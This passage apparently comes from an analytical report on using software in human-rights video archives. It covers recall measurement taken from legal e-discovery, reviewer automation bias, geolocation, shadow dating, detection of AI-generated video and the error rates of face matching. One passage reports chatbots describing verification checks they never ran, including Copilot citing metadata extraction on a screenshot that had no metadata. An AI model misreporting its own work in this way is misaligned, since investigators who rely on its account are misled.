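Lawyers have faced the same problem with emails and memos. In an American civil case, each side must hand over relevant documents that the other requests, which can mean sorting millions of files. In technology-assisted review, lawyers mark documents as relevant or irrelevant, and a program learns from their decisions and puts the remaining documents most likely to be relevant first. The lawyers stop when they are finding few relevant documents. Judge Andrew Peck wrote the first opinion approving the method in 2012, in *Da Silva Moore* (Toal, Chepiga and Gotler, 2026, *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles*). A later New York court called its acceptance "black letter law" (Paul Hastings, *When the AI Is the Reviewer*).

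The usual check is an elusion sample, a random sample of the documents that nobody reviewed. It resembles the sample of unflagged videos above, but it doesn't catch reviewers' mistakes, a serious flaw that ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* illustrates with a hypothetical case. Reviewers have marked 250,000 documents relevant and 750,000 irrelevant, and 4 million remain unread. An elusion sample suggests that 80,000 of the unread documents are relevant, for a recall of 76%. But samples of the reviewers' work show that 10% of the documents marked relevant are irrelevant and 40% of those marked irrelevant are relevant. With these errors included, recall is 37%.

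The gap can be nearly as large in practice. Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* describes a June 2026 study in which the law firm Redgrave reviewed 45,004 documents from an opioid company's archive twice. For a conventional review by 24 people, the elusion sample gave a recall of 100%, but an expert who read a random sample of the whole collection, without knowing how anyone had marked it, put the recall at 64%. Most of the loss came from reviewers who wrongly marked relevant documents as irrelevant, and the program then learned from their mistakes. A generative AI tool reached 88% recall on the same documents and took 18 hours of one lawyer's time, compared with 1,123 hours for the team, though it raised more false alarms.

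A 2018 order by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, sets out a better test. It calls for random samples of 500 documents that reviewers marked relevant, 500 that they rejected and 2,000 that the program excluded from review. An expert on the case judges all 3,000, mixed together, without knowing which group each came from. Multiplying the share of relevant documents in each sample by the size of its group gives an estimate of how many relevant documents were found, wrongly rejected and never reviewed. Recall is the number found divided by the total of all three.

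Video archives could copy this almost unchanged, with confirmed hits, rejected hits and unflagged videos as the piles, but the sample sizes would need to change. In the example archive, finding no misses in a sample of 2,000 unflagged videos would still allow for nearly 1,500 misses overall and a recall as low as 38%. Legal collections have a much higher share of relevant items. The Redgrave expert marked 73 of 1,000 documents relevant, and at that base rate of 7.3% the example's software would have a precision of 88% instead of 8%. This is one reason lawyers can report figures such as the 89% recall and 85% precision that *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review* (2026) gives for a generative AI tool.

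### What courts have accepted

Courts have accepted fairly modest recall. The Broiler Chicken order describes an estimate of 70% to 80% as consistent with an adequate review. In a 2025 case over insulin prices, Judge Rukhsanah Singh accepted a company's commitment to aim for at least 70%, according to eDiscovery Today's *Informal Discovery Dispute as to TAR Implementation Resolved by Court* (2025). But the judge rejected the company's plan to leave some reviewed documents out of the check and ordered it to sample the whole collection.

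An investigator should be wary of applying the 70% recall figure from legal document review to video, because a missed video may be the only record of a death, whereas a missed email often repeats what other emails say. Even under the court order in the Broiler Chicken antitrust case, no recall figure is decisive, and it also matters whether the missed documents are new and important.

In June 2026 a federal court let generative AI make the final decision on relevance in LinkedIn's planned review of 204,444 documents, with people checking samples of its decisions. The plaintiffs asked for error estimates, but Judge Laurel Beeler refused because they had pointed to no specific gap in what LinkedIn had handed over. The judge wrote that the size of the collection "alone does not warrant" such an inquiry (quoted in eDiscovery Today's *Discovery on Discovery*, 2026). ComplexDiscovery's *Federal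 magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* notes that only the party holding the documents can measure what its review missed. Outsiders likewise can't measure what a search of a closed video archive missed, because they can't sample the videos. DLA Piper (2026) still advises companies to measure recall and precision so that they can defend their reviews.

British judges have been more cautious. In *Dr Liza Lovdahl Gormsen v Meta Platforms, Inc. and Others* (2025), the Competition Appeal Tribunal neither required nor banned AI review. ComplexDiscovery reports that the tribunal approved of it as an aid to human reviewers under rigorous checks, but questioned whether language models could handle such a complex case. These are all civil cases about money, and a prosecutor's duty to disclose unflagged material to the accused is a separate matter.

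### When to stop reviewing

A reviewer who works down a ranked list needs a rule for stopping. The plaintiffs in the insulin case wanted to pause and test the review once successive batches contained 10% or fewer relevant documents, but Judge Singh declined to fix such a point in advance. In the example archive, stopping at that point would be far too early, because a batch with 1% relevant videos still has ten times the proportion found in the whole collection.

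*Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) examines a stopping rule with a statistical guarantee. The team first watches randomly chosen videos until it has found, say, 14 relevant ones, then works down the ranked list until it has reached all 14. If recall were still below 80%, the chance of having reached all 14 would be under 5%, since 0.8 to the 14th power is 0.044. With 22 relevant videos in the sample, the team could stop after reaching 21 with the same guarantee. A larger sample therefore helps the team avoid reviewing far past its goal.

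Every rule with a guarantee requires watching many videos because relevant ones are rare. In the example archive, finding 14 relevant videos by random sampling would mean watching about 14,000. Guaranteeing 90% recall takes 29 relevant videos, or about 29,000 viewings, almost the same as the 30,000 clean samples above.

Other methods build the random choices into the review itself. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) points out that these methods make the ranking less efficient and that users of commercial software often cannot apply them. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) reports that one such method, AutoStop, needs about 20 gigabytes of memory for 15,000 documents, and that the requirement grows with the square of the number of documents. For a million videos, that would be about 89 terabytes.

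### Reviewers who tire or disagree

If reviewers wrongly reject one correct hit in ten, only 810 of the 1,000 relevant videos reach the confirmed collection, and recall falls from 90% to 81%. Sampling the unflagged videos will not reveal this loss. Overall recall is the product of the fractions kept at each stage. If frame sampling had also lost a fifth of the relevant videos before detection, recall would be 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 65%.

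Fatigue probably makes reviewers reject more correct hits by mistake. The 10,890 hits in the example take 57 eight-hour days to watch, and 11 out of 12 are wrong. A reviewer who has just seen 40 drainpipes expects the next hit to be a drainpipe too. Managers can test for this by mixing in videos they already know are correct hits and comparing how many each reviewer rejects early and late in a shift.

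Even a rested expert's judgments are an imperfect standard for measuring a search. In the Redgrave study, researchers showed the expert the AI's reasoning for documents he had marked irrelevant. He changed his mind about ten, so he had originally missed at least 10 of 83 relevant documents.

Having two people watch every hit exposes some of these errors, but their simple agreement rate is misleadingly high when most hits are wrong. Suppose two reviewers each approve 900 of the 10,890 hits, including 805 that both approve. They agree on 98% of all the hits, but on only 81% of the 995 videos that at least one of them approved. A third person should watch the 190 disputed videos.

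### Labels seen before the video

Reviewers usually see the software's label or description along with the clip, and it can change what they notice. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment on this bias by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with an AI's suggested rating beside them. The researchers made the suggestion wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

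The effect was much smaller when people had to give their own answer first. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Each person judged from a picture whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, then received advice and could change their answer. When an AI's advice was wrong, an estimated 18% of the public and 8% of the cadets switched to the wrong answer. Rejecting correct advice was more common, and both groups did so in about 45% of all the trials counted. The tasks differ too much to show that answering first reduced the effect, but it is an easy precaution.

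Experience may offer some protection against automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online workers on tasks they had no stake in, and the evidence of bias was much weaker among experts doing their own jobs. The mammogram experiment is a reason not to rely on this, since its radiologists were experts reading the kind of image they read at work.

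The effort that software demands also affects reviewers' decisions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, who corrected fewer of an AI's errors when each correction took extra work. If a reviewer can approve a hit with one click but must fill in a form to reject it, false approvals will accumulate in the archive. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people who disliked AI were more accurate overall at checking its suggestions, although they also wrongly changed more of the correct ones. Better software may not solve the problem, since a 2016 review cited by Kahn and colleagues found more automation bias with consistently accurate systems than with erratic ones.

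A written explanation can be more persuasive than a label. Cameron notes that the AI's reasoning led the Redgrave expert to change or soften his view in 16 of 151 close calls. He may have been right, but nobody more senior checked, and the researchers did not test whether the AI's reasoning could also lead him to abandon correct decisions. A video reviewer could be misled in the same way. After reading "soldier fires at a fleeing man", the reviewer could believe they see the soldier fire when the footage shows only a raised rifle and a man running.

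Eron and colleagues ask whether researchers should watch the original before they see a model's description, and whether the description should stay hidden until they request it. The mammogram results support both practices. An archive could have reviewers write down what they see, then show them the software's description and record any changes they make to their account. Where a reviewer's account and the software's description differ, a second reviewer could watch the clip without seeing either.

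### Places where the search finds less

A single recall figure can hide large differences between places. Suppose 800 of the example's 1,000 relevant videos come from a capital and 200 from a rural province. The software finds 780 in the capital and 120 in the province, 900 in all. Overall recall is still 90%, but it is 98% in the capital and 60% in the province. The capital then appears to have 6.5 times as many relevant videos as the province, when it actually has 4 times as many.

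Software can do worse in one place than another, for example because its developers trained it on pictures of other landscapes or because its speech recognition can't handle the local dialect. It may also lack local knowledge. Eron and colleagues describe a model that was given a picture showing a police box in Dhaka that belongs to the Fulbaria Traffic Zone. The model placed the picture in Fulbaria, but the box stands in Chankharpul. A search for Chankharpul among that model's locations would miss the picture.

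Measuring recall separately for each place takes many samples. If the example archive covered ten provinces of equal size, each with 100 relevant videos, showing 90% recall in every province would take about 30,000 clean samples in each, or 300,000 altogether. Using seeds from every province is more realistic, even with only 20 from each. If the software finds 19 of 20 in one province and 11 of 20 in another, the investigator knows to lower the threshold in the second.

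Testing the software cannot reveal events whose footage never entered the archive. Footage is scarcer where few people have phones, where soldiers search phones at checkpoints, or where everyone who saw a killing is dead. A network shutdown can keep footage offline, and platforms or the people who posted it often remove it soon after it goes online, as Nesta notes. As a result, the archive may hold nothing from the day of a town's worst abuses.

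An empty search result can be weak evidence that an event did not happen. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 50% chance that an air strike hit a village. If it did, there is perhaps a 40% chance that someone filmed it and posted the video, a 75% chance that the archive saved the video before it disappeared, and a 90% chance that the software flags it. Multiplied together, these give a 27% chance that the search finds the video. The search would therefore miss a real strike 73% of the time, so an empty result should lower the investigator's estimate only from 50% to about 42%. In the centre of a capital, where dozens of people would have filmed the same explosion, an empty result would be much stronger evidence that no strike happened.

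## Checking whether a video is genuine, and where and when it was filmed

Verification begins once a reviewer has confirmed what a clip shows. Investigators usually look for the earliest copy first, then examine the file, work out where and when it was filmed, and look for independent evidence of the same event. Software helps at every step, mostly by making suggestions that a person has to test.

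| Step | What software can do | What a person still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Find the earliest copy | Match frames against the web and the archive | Trace the first uploader |
| Examine the file | Read metadata, check signatures, estimate whether a model generated the video | Explain oddities that genuine files also have |
| Fix the place | Suggest coordinates | Match buildings and roads to satellite images |
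| Fix the time | Calculate the sun's position, retrieve weather records | Measure shadows and choose among possible dates |
| Corroborate | Align recordings by their sound | Judge whether the sources are independent |

### Old footage passed off as new

An easy way to mislead an investigator is to repost a real recording with a false caption. Investigators check for this by running several clear frames from the clip through a reverse image search to find an earlier copy, because examining the pixels of a real recording will not expose a false caption. Tools such as Google's image search and TinEye turn a picture's colours, shapes and textures into a fingerprint and look for matches in their databases, as CJR's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (2025) explains. A match dated before the alleged event disproves the caption. Finding no match proves much less, because the tools cannot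 find a clip that has only circulated in private groups.

An archive can run the same check on its own collection, with the perceptual hashes and embeddings it uses to find duplicates. This can find clips that no web search would return, because the archive may hold the only surviving copy of a video that a platform deleted years ago.

Chatbots are unreliable at identifying where and when a picture was taken. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave seven chatbots ten published news photographs and asked for the place, date and photographer of each. Only 14 of 280 answers were correct on all three. Most of the chatbots searched using a written description of the picture, which can fit many pictures. One mistook a kitchen wrecked by the 2023 earthquake in Morocco for one shelled in Ukraine. In an archive search, that error would present earthquake damage as evidence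 of a possible war crime.

The test dates from August 2025, and later models are stronger. But it also showed that a chatbot's answer can list checks that were never run. Microsoft's Copilot misidentified a photograph of earthquake damage in Myanmar as a cathedral in Moscow. Its answer listed metadata extraction, reverse image searches and the use of a shadow-measuring tool, but the file was a screenshot with no such metadata. An investigator should repeat every check that a chatbot lists.

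The first uploader may still have the original file, other clips from the same minutes and the names of witnesses. The uploader's older posts may show whether they live in the area. Investigators also have to convert the upload time to local time, because a post stamped 22:30 UTC on 3 May went online at 01:30 on 4 May in Damascus.

### What the file can show

An original video file may contain metadata giving the time, location and phone model. Social media platforms strip most of this, so missing metadata is no reason to suspect a fake. Bisoyi warns in *Visual Truths and Factual Realities* that people can alter or fabricate such data, and a phone's clock may be wrong. Investigators therefore check the metadata against the footage. For example, if the metadata gives the time as three in the afternoon, shadows in the video should not point west.

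Phone software may blend several frames into one and reconstruct missing detail, and satellite images may also be sharpened. Such processing rarely matters for a burning building, but it can matter a great deal for an object a few pixels wide in someone's hand, because sharpening may give it the hard edges of a pistol. Bisoyi, a legal scholar at the Technical University of Munich, argues that courts need the unprocessed image data, an account of the processing, expert analysis and corroborating evidence. An archive that copied its videos from social media can almost never supply unprocessed data. Its best safeguard is a second recording from another phone, and it should not base an accusation on a tiny detail that only one camera recorded.

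### Fixing the place

Geolocation means finding where a video was filmed by matching what it shows to a map or satellite image. Suppose a clip's caption says it shows a strike on a market in a particular town. At one point in the clip, a minaret stands directly in front of a water tower. The investigator finds both on a satellite image and draws a line through them. The camera must have been somewhere on that line. A moment later, the corner of a school lines up with a telephone mast, which gives a second line. The two lines cross at a street corner, and the investigator checks that location against smaller details in the clip, such as the bend in the road and the number of windows facing it.

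The investigator also has to look for anything that does not fit. Many towns have rows of identical apartment blocks, so even ten matching features are weak evidence if the suspected street has a side road that is missing from the video. A missing wall may be explained by an earlier bombing, but that explanation needs its own evidence, such as an older satellite image.

### How models find a place and how they go wrong

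A model can suggest a starting point for locating a clip that has no caption. In the Bangladesh investigation, the VSIN platform used Gemini with Google's location data to propose coordinates and addresses. The model correctly placed a picture at the Barishal bus stand from a partly visible petrol station sign. But according to Eron and colleagues, it wrongly placed a video at Sheikh Borhanuddin College because of a sign with the college's name, which marks the start of the road to the college. It also wrongly placed a police box in the traffic zone named on the box. In both cases the model read the words correctly but misidentified what they referred to, an error that someone from Dhaka might have seen at once.

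In *SIGNPOST-Bench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly written words affect AI models' estimates of where an image was taken. They digitally replaced the signs in 5,111 scenes with conflicting place names and asked 20 models for coordinates. The median error rose from 282 km to 1,347 km. When the new text named a place the researchers could find on a map, 6.5% to 20.1% of answers, depending on the model, fell within 50 km of that place. Warning two of the models about such conflicts did not reliably help. War footage contains many misleading names even without tampering. For example, a restaurant called Damascus may be in Berlin.

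Captions can mislead models too. *GeoContext* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested how well five models could tell where street photographs were taken. Some prompts included a hint such as "I took this photo near" a named landmark, which was up to 6 km from the true location. When the photograph offered few clues, the typical answer was exactly as far from the true location as the landmark was, as it would be if the model had repeated the hint. An archive should therefore ask the model for a location before giving it the caption, because the caption is the claim being checked.

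Zhang and Wang also asked models whether photographs came from within 150 metres of a named place. The models accepted 69.9% of the true claims and 37.7% of the false ones, and gave a confidence of at least 0.8 for most of the false claims they accepted. If 80 of 100 captions were true, the models would accept 56 true captions and about 8 false ones, so the share of true captions would rise only from 80% to 88%. When the photograph came from another continent, the models accepted just 5% of the claims. A model may therefore catch a Moroccan kitchen captioned "Kharkiv" but miss a caption that places a killing at a rebel checkpoint when it happened at an army checkpoint three streets away.

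Models are also better at naming the right place than at explaining their answer. *GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao and colleagues, 2026) contains 800 explanations by top players of the game GeoGuessr, including the world champion, of how they located 500 scenes. Large models such as Gemini and GPT-5 rivalled these players at naming the location but were worse at giving reasons that a person can check. Small open models gave explanations only slightly better than those of a language model that was told the location and invented reasons without seeing the picture. This is a particular problem for archives that keep sensitive footage on their own machines, where small open models are the easiest to run.

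The best models have improved quickly. In Bellingcat's 500 tests in June 2025, one version of ChatGPT came first, but Google Lens still beat most models, according to GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*. In September 2026 Anthropic claimed that its models were approaching "superhuman capabilities for geolocating outdoor photos". Postma and Ramalho tested this claim for Bellingcat in *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?* (2026). They found big improvements but concluded that people remain key. If a location is to be used as evidence, a person still has to draw the lines on the satellite image, however good the model's suggestion.

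The ability to work out where a video was filmed also endangers people who film. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) covers tests of finding people from fragmentary information, and reports that models could do some military and intelligence tasks that once required scarce experts. An archive can publish the location of a strike without revealing where it was filmed from.

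### Fixing the date and the hour

In the market clip, a road sign on a pole two metres tall casts a shadow three metres long on level ground, so the sun is about 34° above the horizon (the angle whose tangent is 2/3). At 36° north on 20 December, the sun reaches at most 31°, and the pole's shadow would be at least 3.4 metres long even at noon. If the location is correct, the clip was not filmed on the date in the caption.

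The shadow's direction narrows the date further. On the satellite image the street runs due east, and the shadow lies 29° to the north of it, so it points east-north-east and the sun is in the west-south-west. The sun's height *a* depends on the latitude φ, the hour angle *H* (15° for each hour from solar noon) and the declination δ, the latitude at which the sun is directly overhead that day:

sin *a* = sin φ sin δ + cos φ cos δ cos *H*

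On the equinoxes δ is zero, so cos *H* is sin 34° divided by cos 36°. This makes *H* about 47°, or a little over three hours after solar noon. A second formula gives the direction of the shadow, and only two times of year fit the clip:

| Date | Afternoon time when the sun is 34° high | Direction of the shadow |
|---|---|---|
| 20 December | Never | None |
| 21 March or 23 September | 3 h 7 min after solar noon | East-north-east, as in the clip |
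| 21 June | 4 h 18 min after solar noon | Slightly south of east |

A 10% error in a shadow's length would shift the estimated time by about a quarter of an hour, and a 5° error in its direction would shift the estimated date by about a week. Sloping ground adds more error. Analysts cannot use shadows to tell spring from autumn or one year from another, because the sun takes nearly the same path on the corresponding dates.

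Weather records and satellite images can then narrow down when the clip was filmed. In the clip, the road is wet although the sun is shining. A satellite image from 19 March shows the market roof intact, and one from 24 March shows a hole in it. If the nearest weather station recorded rain between those dates only on the morning of the 22nd, the strike probably took place that afternoon. This would be much less certain if the station were 60 km away. The clip shows a real strike, but it happened nine months before the date in the caption. An investigator who had trusted the caption and looked up which air force was flying on 20 December might have accused the wrong one.

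Software can do the sun calculations instantly, and researchers have automated the whole comparison. Zhang and Wang cite a 2018 method that calculated the sun's position from a single shadow and flagged 91.5% of photographs with falsified times or places. That figure does not show how many accurate captions the method would reject.

Smoke can date a recording more precisely than shadows can. A plume changes shape from second to second, so two cameras that recorded the same shape must have been running at the same moment. Forensic Architecture used smoke to reconstruct attacks on Rafah in August 2014, which Amnesty International could not investigate from inside Gaza. According to Aronson, analysts placed photographs and videos in a 3D model of the city and used smoke, witness testimony and metadata to put them on a common timeline. They then checked the result against shadows.

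### Aligning many recordings: the Maidan killings

On the morning of 20 February 2014, the Berkut special police and other Interior Ministry forces fatally shot 47 civilians near Kyiv's Independence Square, the Maidan. Police also died that morning, and the police side said protesters and snipers had fired on them. Lawyers for the victims' families had to show whether the protesters posed a threat when they were shot. They had 520 videos, about 65 hours in all, mostly from the internet and without times or locations.

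An analyst who knew the city spent eight months aligning the videos by eye and ear. The recordings covered 4 hours 37 minutes, with large gaps. The people filming stood far apart, smoke covered the scene and many people wore similar clothes, so two videos of the same second often showed nothing in common.

*Reconstructing Human Rights Violations Using Large Eyewitness Video Collections* (Aronson, Cole and colleagues, 2018) describes how a Carnegie Mellon team used sound to match video clips. Software cut the videos at every scene change and kept the 4,537 clips that lasted at least seven seconds. It listed the sounds in each clip in order, using a fixed vocabulary that included gunshots, explosions, screams, wind and loudspeakers. It then looked for clips with similar sequences, and people checked each probable match.

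They also had to correct for the speed of sound, which is about 331 metres per second in freezing air. If one phone is 50 metres from a rifle and another is 400 metres away, the sound of a shot reaches the second phone just over a second after the first. Aligning the two recordings by that sound alone would put their pictures about a second out of sync, and a man in one of them could appear to fall before anyone had fired.

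The software aligned 4 hours 16 minutes of video in a few days. Adding the analyst's work brought the total to 6 hours 52 minutes, about an eighth of the footage the software processed. Judging by the totals, their results overlapped by only about two hours. The software therefore added more than two hours but missed more than half of what the analyst found, so neither could have replaced the other.

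Geolocation worked less well. The software compared frames with geotagged pictures from Google Street View and Flickr, and a person accepted or rejected each suggestion. This method located about 12% of the videos. Another 21% were filmed indoors or had nothing recognisable in view, and the software failed on the remaining two-thirds. Newer models would probably help most here, since they do not need a matching photograph.

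SITU Research, a design practice in New York, put the results on a map with a timeline so that users could play every recording of a chosen moment. For three of the deaths, it combined the footage with autopsy reports and a 3D scan of the site, according to its *Euromaidan Event Reconstruction*. A wound shows the bullet's path through the body and the video shows which way the body was facing, so together they indicate where the shot came from. The families' lawyer, Oleksandra Yatsenko, said the work proved that the fatal shots came from the sector where the police stood, according to Ukraine Crisis Media Center's *3D reconstruction of the Maidan shootings of February 20, 2014*. Yatsenko represents one side in the case, and locating the shots in a sector does not identify an individual shooter.

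Aronson and colleagues did not verify each video, because the lawyers had supplied the collection, though they say they would have done so in an investigation of their own. Alignment provides some verification. If the gunshots in one clip match those in six others to a fraction of a second, the clip almost certainly dates from that morning. This works only for footage the team aligned, and only if the recordings are independent, and about a fifth of the processed footage was duplicates.

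### Detectors of AI-generated video

Detectors of AI-generated video are trained on real recordings and on the output of video generators. They learn traces that generators leave in the picture and give each new video a score. In the SAFE challenge, a 2025 competition for such detectors, the organisers kept the test videos secret and ran the teams' software themselves, without internet access. Trapeznikov, Mancino-Ball and colleagues report the results for 13 generators and 21 sources of real video in *Advancing Reliable Synthetic Video Detection*.

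The organisers ranked teams by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of fakes that a detector catches and the share of genuine videos that it passes. On untouched files, the best team caught 84% of fakes and passed 88% of genuine videos, scoring 0.86. The organisers then processed 162 of the videos in 14 ordinary ways, such as compressing them or adding captions. The same team's score fell to 0.74, as it caught 66% of fakes and passed 82% of genuine videos. The processed videos are much more like those in an archive, because platforms compress almost everything that people upload.

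Filming a screen with another camera reduced the detectors' accuracy the most. Afterwards, the leading detectors separated fakes from genuine videos only slightly better than chance, and they wrongly flagged more of the genuine ones. Investigators often receive security footage in this form, because a shopkeeper has filmed the monitor with a phone.

Suppose that an archive runs the best detector on 10,000 processed videos, of which 100 are fakes:

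| | Flagged as fake | Passed as genuine |
|---|---|---|
| 100 fakes | 66 | 34 |
| 9,900 genuine videos | 1,782 | 8,118 |

Only 66 of the 1,848 flagged videos (3.6%) are fake. The archive would have cast doubt on 1,782 genuine recordings, some of which may be the only evidence of a death, and still have accepted 34 fakes. A false alarm rate of 1% would cut the wrongly flagged videos to 99, but no detector in the competition could work below that rate.

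A flag is more likely to be right when fakes are common. If 300 of 1,000 viral clips posted in the hours after an attack were fake, the same detector would flag 198 of the fakes and 126 of the genuine videos, so 61% of its flags would be right. This makes a detector more useful for deciding which viral clip to examine first than for screening an archive.

The competition's generators date from 2025 or earlier, and none of its real footage came from a war. Both generators and detectors have changed since. An archive can use its own older videos to measure one part of a detector's accuracy, its false alarm rate. Videos that the archive saved in 2013 cannot come from a modern generator, so if a detector flags 200 out of 1,000 of them, its false alarm rate on that kind of footage is about 20%.

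General chatbots make the same error. In the Tow Center's test, every model misidentified at least one genuine press photograph as AI-generated, and the ChatGPT version that had scored highest in Bellingcat's geolocation tests two months earlier misidentified six of the ten. GPT-5 rejected a Reuters photograph of destruction in Gaza partly because it found no published copy, a test that an eyewitness's first upload would also fail.

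Geolocation can expose many generated scenes, because an invented street will not match a satellite image, but it fails when the forger starts from a real picture. Most of the fakes in the SAFE challenge began with a frame from a genuine video, which the generator animated. A forger could do the same with a photograph of the market and add an explosion. The minaret and the water tower would still match the satellite image, and only other recordings, witnesses or the absence of damage in later satellite images could show that no bomb fell.

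### Signed provenance data

Provenance standards attach proof of origin to genuine recordings instead of looking for traces of faking. The best known comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. A device that supports the standard computes a hash of the video it records, adds details such as the time and the camera model, and signs the whole record with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Editing software that supports the standard can add its own signed record of each change.

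A valid signature shows that a particular key signed the file and that nobody has altered it since, though someone who steals the key can sign anything. This is stronger than an archive's own hash, which can reveal only changes made after the archive collected the file. A signature does not show that the event was real, because a signing camera will also sign a recording of a staged scene or of a screen playing a fake. The recorded time and place come from the device's clock and satellite positioning, and armies jam and falsify satellite signals in war zones.

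Most footage from war zones will have no signature. Many phones do not produce one, platforms and messaging apps often remove it, and the early years of the Syrian war predate the standard. A missing signature is therefore not evidence of forgery, and an archive that treated it that way would mainly reject footage from people with cheap phones. Signatures can also put witnesses at risk if the signed record links a video to one person's device. Specialised apps avoid some of these problems. The app eyeWitness to Atrocities, for example, records the time and location, computes a hash and lets the user send the file directly to the organisation that runs it, so no platform can strip the data.

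### Staged scenes

A staged scene can pass every technical check, because a real camera recorded it at a real place and time. Selective filming is far more common and also misleads. Armed groups in Syria filmed their weapons and victories for publicity and, as Aronson notes, avoided distributing footage of their defeats. Such a video can be good evidence that a group had a certain missile but poor evidence of how the battle went.

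To test for staging, investigators look for recordings by people with no link to the person filming, for footage from before and after the event, and for hospital or burial records. Shadows can also reveal a break in filming. Three hours after noon at the equinox, the shadow of the two-metre pole in the market town grows by about 45 centimetres in 20 minutes. If a film presents two shots as continuous but the shadow is that much longer in the second, somebody stopped the camera for about 20 minutes. The person filming may have been hiding from a second strike, so the gap is a reason to ask them what happened.

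## Linking a video to a person, unit or state

An archive holds a verified clip of a killing, and investigators have identified the street and the date. In the clip, a man in camouflage points a rifle at a prisoner, a shot sounds and the prisoner falls. A prosecutor who wants to charge the gunman and his commander still has to prove several separate claims, and the clip alone proves almost none of them.

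| Claim | What the clip can offer | What has to come from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| This face is that man | A face to compare | Photographs of known people, and proof that he was there that day |
| This uniform is that unit | Patches, camouflage, vehicle markings | Records of which units held the street |
| This weapon belongs to that army | The type, perhaps a serial number | Who bought, inherited or captured such weapons |
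| This man fired | Movement, flash, sound | Other camera angles, the wound, the positions of other gunmen |
| This commander is responsible | Often nothing | The chain of command that day, what he knew and what he did about it |

An accusation that depends on several uncertain claims is less certain than any one of them. If investigators are 90% sure of a man's name, 90% sure that he fired, 90% sure of his unit and 90% sure who commanded it, and their mistakes are independent, the whole accusation has about a 66% chance of being right.

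### How face matching works

Face-matching software finds a face in a frame, aligns it to a standard position and computes an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the face. Developers train the model on several pictures of each person so that pictures of the same person get similar embeddings. The software reports a match when the similarity between two embeddings is above a set threshold. A false match is a match between two different people.

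The chance that a face match is right depends on the similarity score, on how many other faces the software compared, and on whether they included a picture of the man in the video. As with an object detector's score, a similarity of 0.97 therefore does not mean a 97% chance of being right.

### Grouping faces without naming anyone

Face-matching software can compare the faces within an archive and give everyone who reappears a label such as "person 14". The researchers in Bangladesh used face matching in this way. The matches can reveal a good deal about a person even without a name. Person 14 might shoot a prisoner in one clip, stand beside a numbered vehicle in another and answer to a nickname in a third.

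Grouping faces produces false matches, and their number grows roughly with the square of the number of faces. An archive with 100,000 faces contains about 5 billion pairs. At one false match per million comparisons, the software would wrongly link about 5,000 of them. One false link can also join two groups, so the software may treat a man filmed shooting a prisoner and a man filmed beside a vehicle as the same person when they are not. Grouping only the 500 faces filmed at one incident cuts the comparisons to about 125,000, and at the same error rate there would usually be no false links.

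Reviewers can check a group of linked clips by looking for a recurring scar, tattoo or repaired strap. Archives should protect these groups as carefully as names. If a government seizes an archive that links 40 clips of one protester, identifying that person in one clip identifies them in all 40.

### Searching a database of named people

To name person 14, investigators have to compare his face with pictures of people whose names they know, such as passport photographs or social media profiles. If a database holds 10 million people and the software makes one false match per million comparisons, each search returns about 10 wrong candidates. If there is an even chance that the man is in the database, and the software finds him 90% of the time when he is, the average search returns 0.45 right candidates. A candidate picked at random is therefore right about 4% of the time (0.45 out of 10.45).

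Careful viewing does not prevent false matches. The software has picked out the handful of people in 10 million who look most like the gunman, so a reviewer will probably find at least one of them convincing, whether or not the gunman is on the list.

Raising the threshold makes candidates more reliable. If false matches fell to one per 100 million comparisons, a search would return an average of only 0.1 wrong candidates. Even if the software then found the man only 70% of the time, a candidate would be right 78% of the time.

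Information unrelated to the man's looks helps more. For example, records might show that a brigade of 2,000 soldiers held the town. If the wrong candidates were a random draw from the database, only one in 5,000 of them would have served in that brigade. Lookalikes are mostly men of similar age and origin, so one in 500 is a more cautious guess. At that rate, checking the candidates against the brigade's records would leave an average of 0.02 wrong candidates and 0.45 right ones, so a candidate found in the records would be the gunman about 96% of the time. This assumes that the gunman belonged to the brigade and that its records are complete.

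Some systems apply no threshold and always return a fixed number of faces. In the presentation *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026), who works on face-recognition testing at the US standards institute NIST, points out that such a search gives a false alarm every time the person is missing from the database. Grother also describes a procedure with Clearview AI's software in which the user searches at a high threshold and can lower it if nothing comes back. Lowering it gives the user candidates to investigate, but the empty first search was a sign that the person might not be in the database.

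### Error rates in official tests

The best algorithms do far better than the example. *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (ID Tech, 2024) describes the results of NIST's 2024 test of database searches, in which an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC missed 0.15% of the people who were in the database. When the person was not in the database, it returned a false candidate in one in 1,000 searches. If there is an even chance that the man is in the database, a candidate it returned would be right more than 99% of the time.

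Grother says a search will succeed every time if the algorithm is a recent leading one, the person is in the database, the stored picture is not too old, nobody has manipulated the image and its quality is reasonable. War footage is often of poor quality, and an investigator can seldom be sure that the person is in the database. The choice of software also matters. NIST (2020) found that one version of NEC's algorithm missed twenty times as many people as a slower NEC version.

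British police search about 19 million custody photographs with software from the company Cognitec. The National Physical Laboratory (2025) tested it, and the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports that at the setting police use, it returned the right person in over 99% of searches when that person was in the collection. At a lower setting, false positives were very unequal, as The Guardian's *Home Office admits facial recognition tech issue with black and Asian subjects* (2025) reported:

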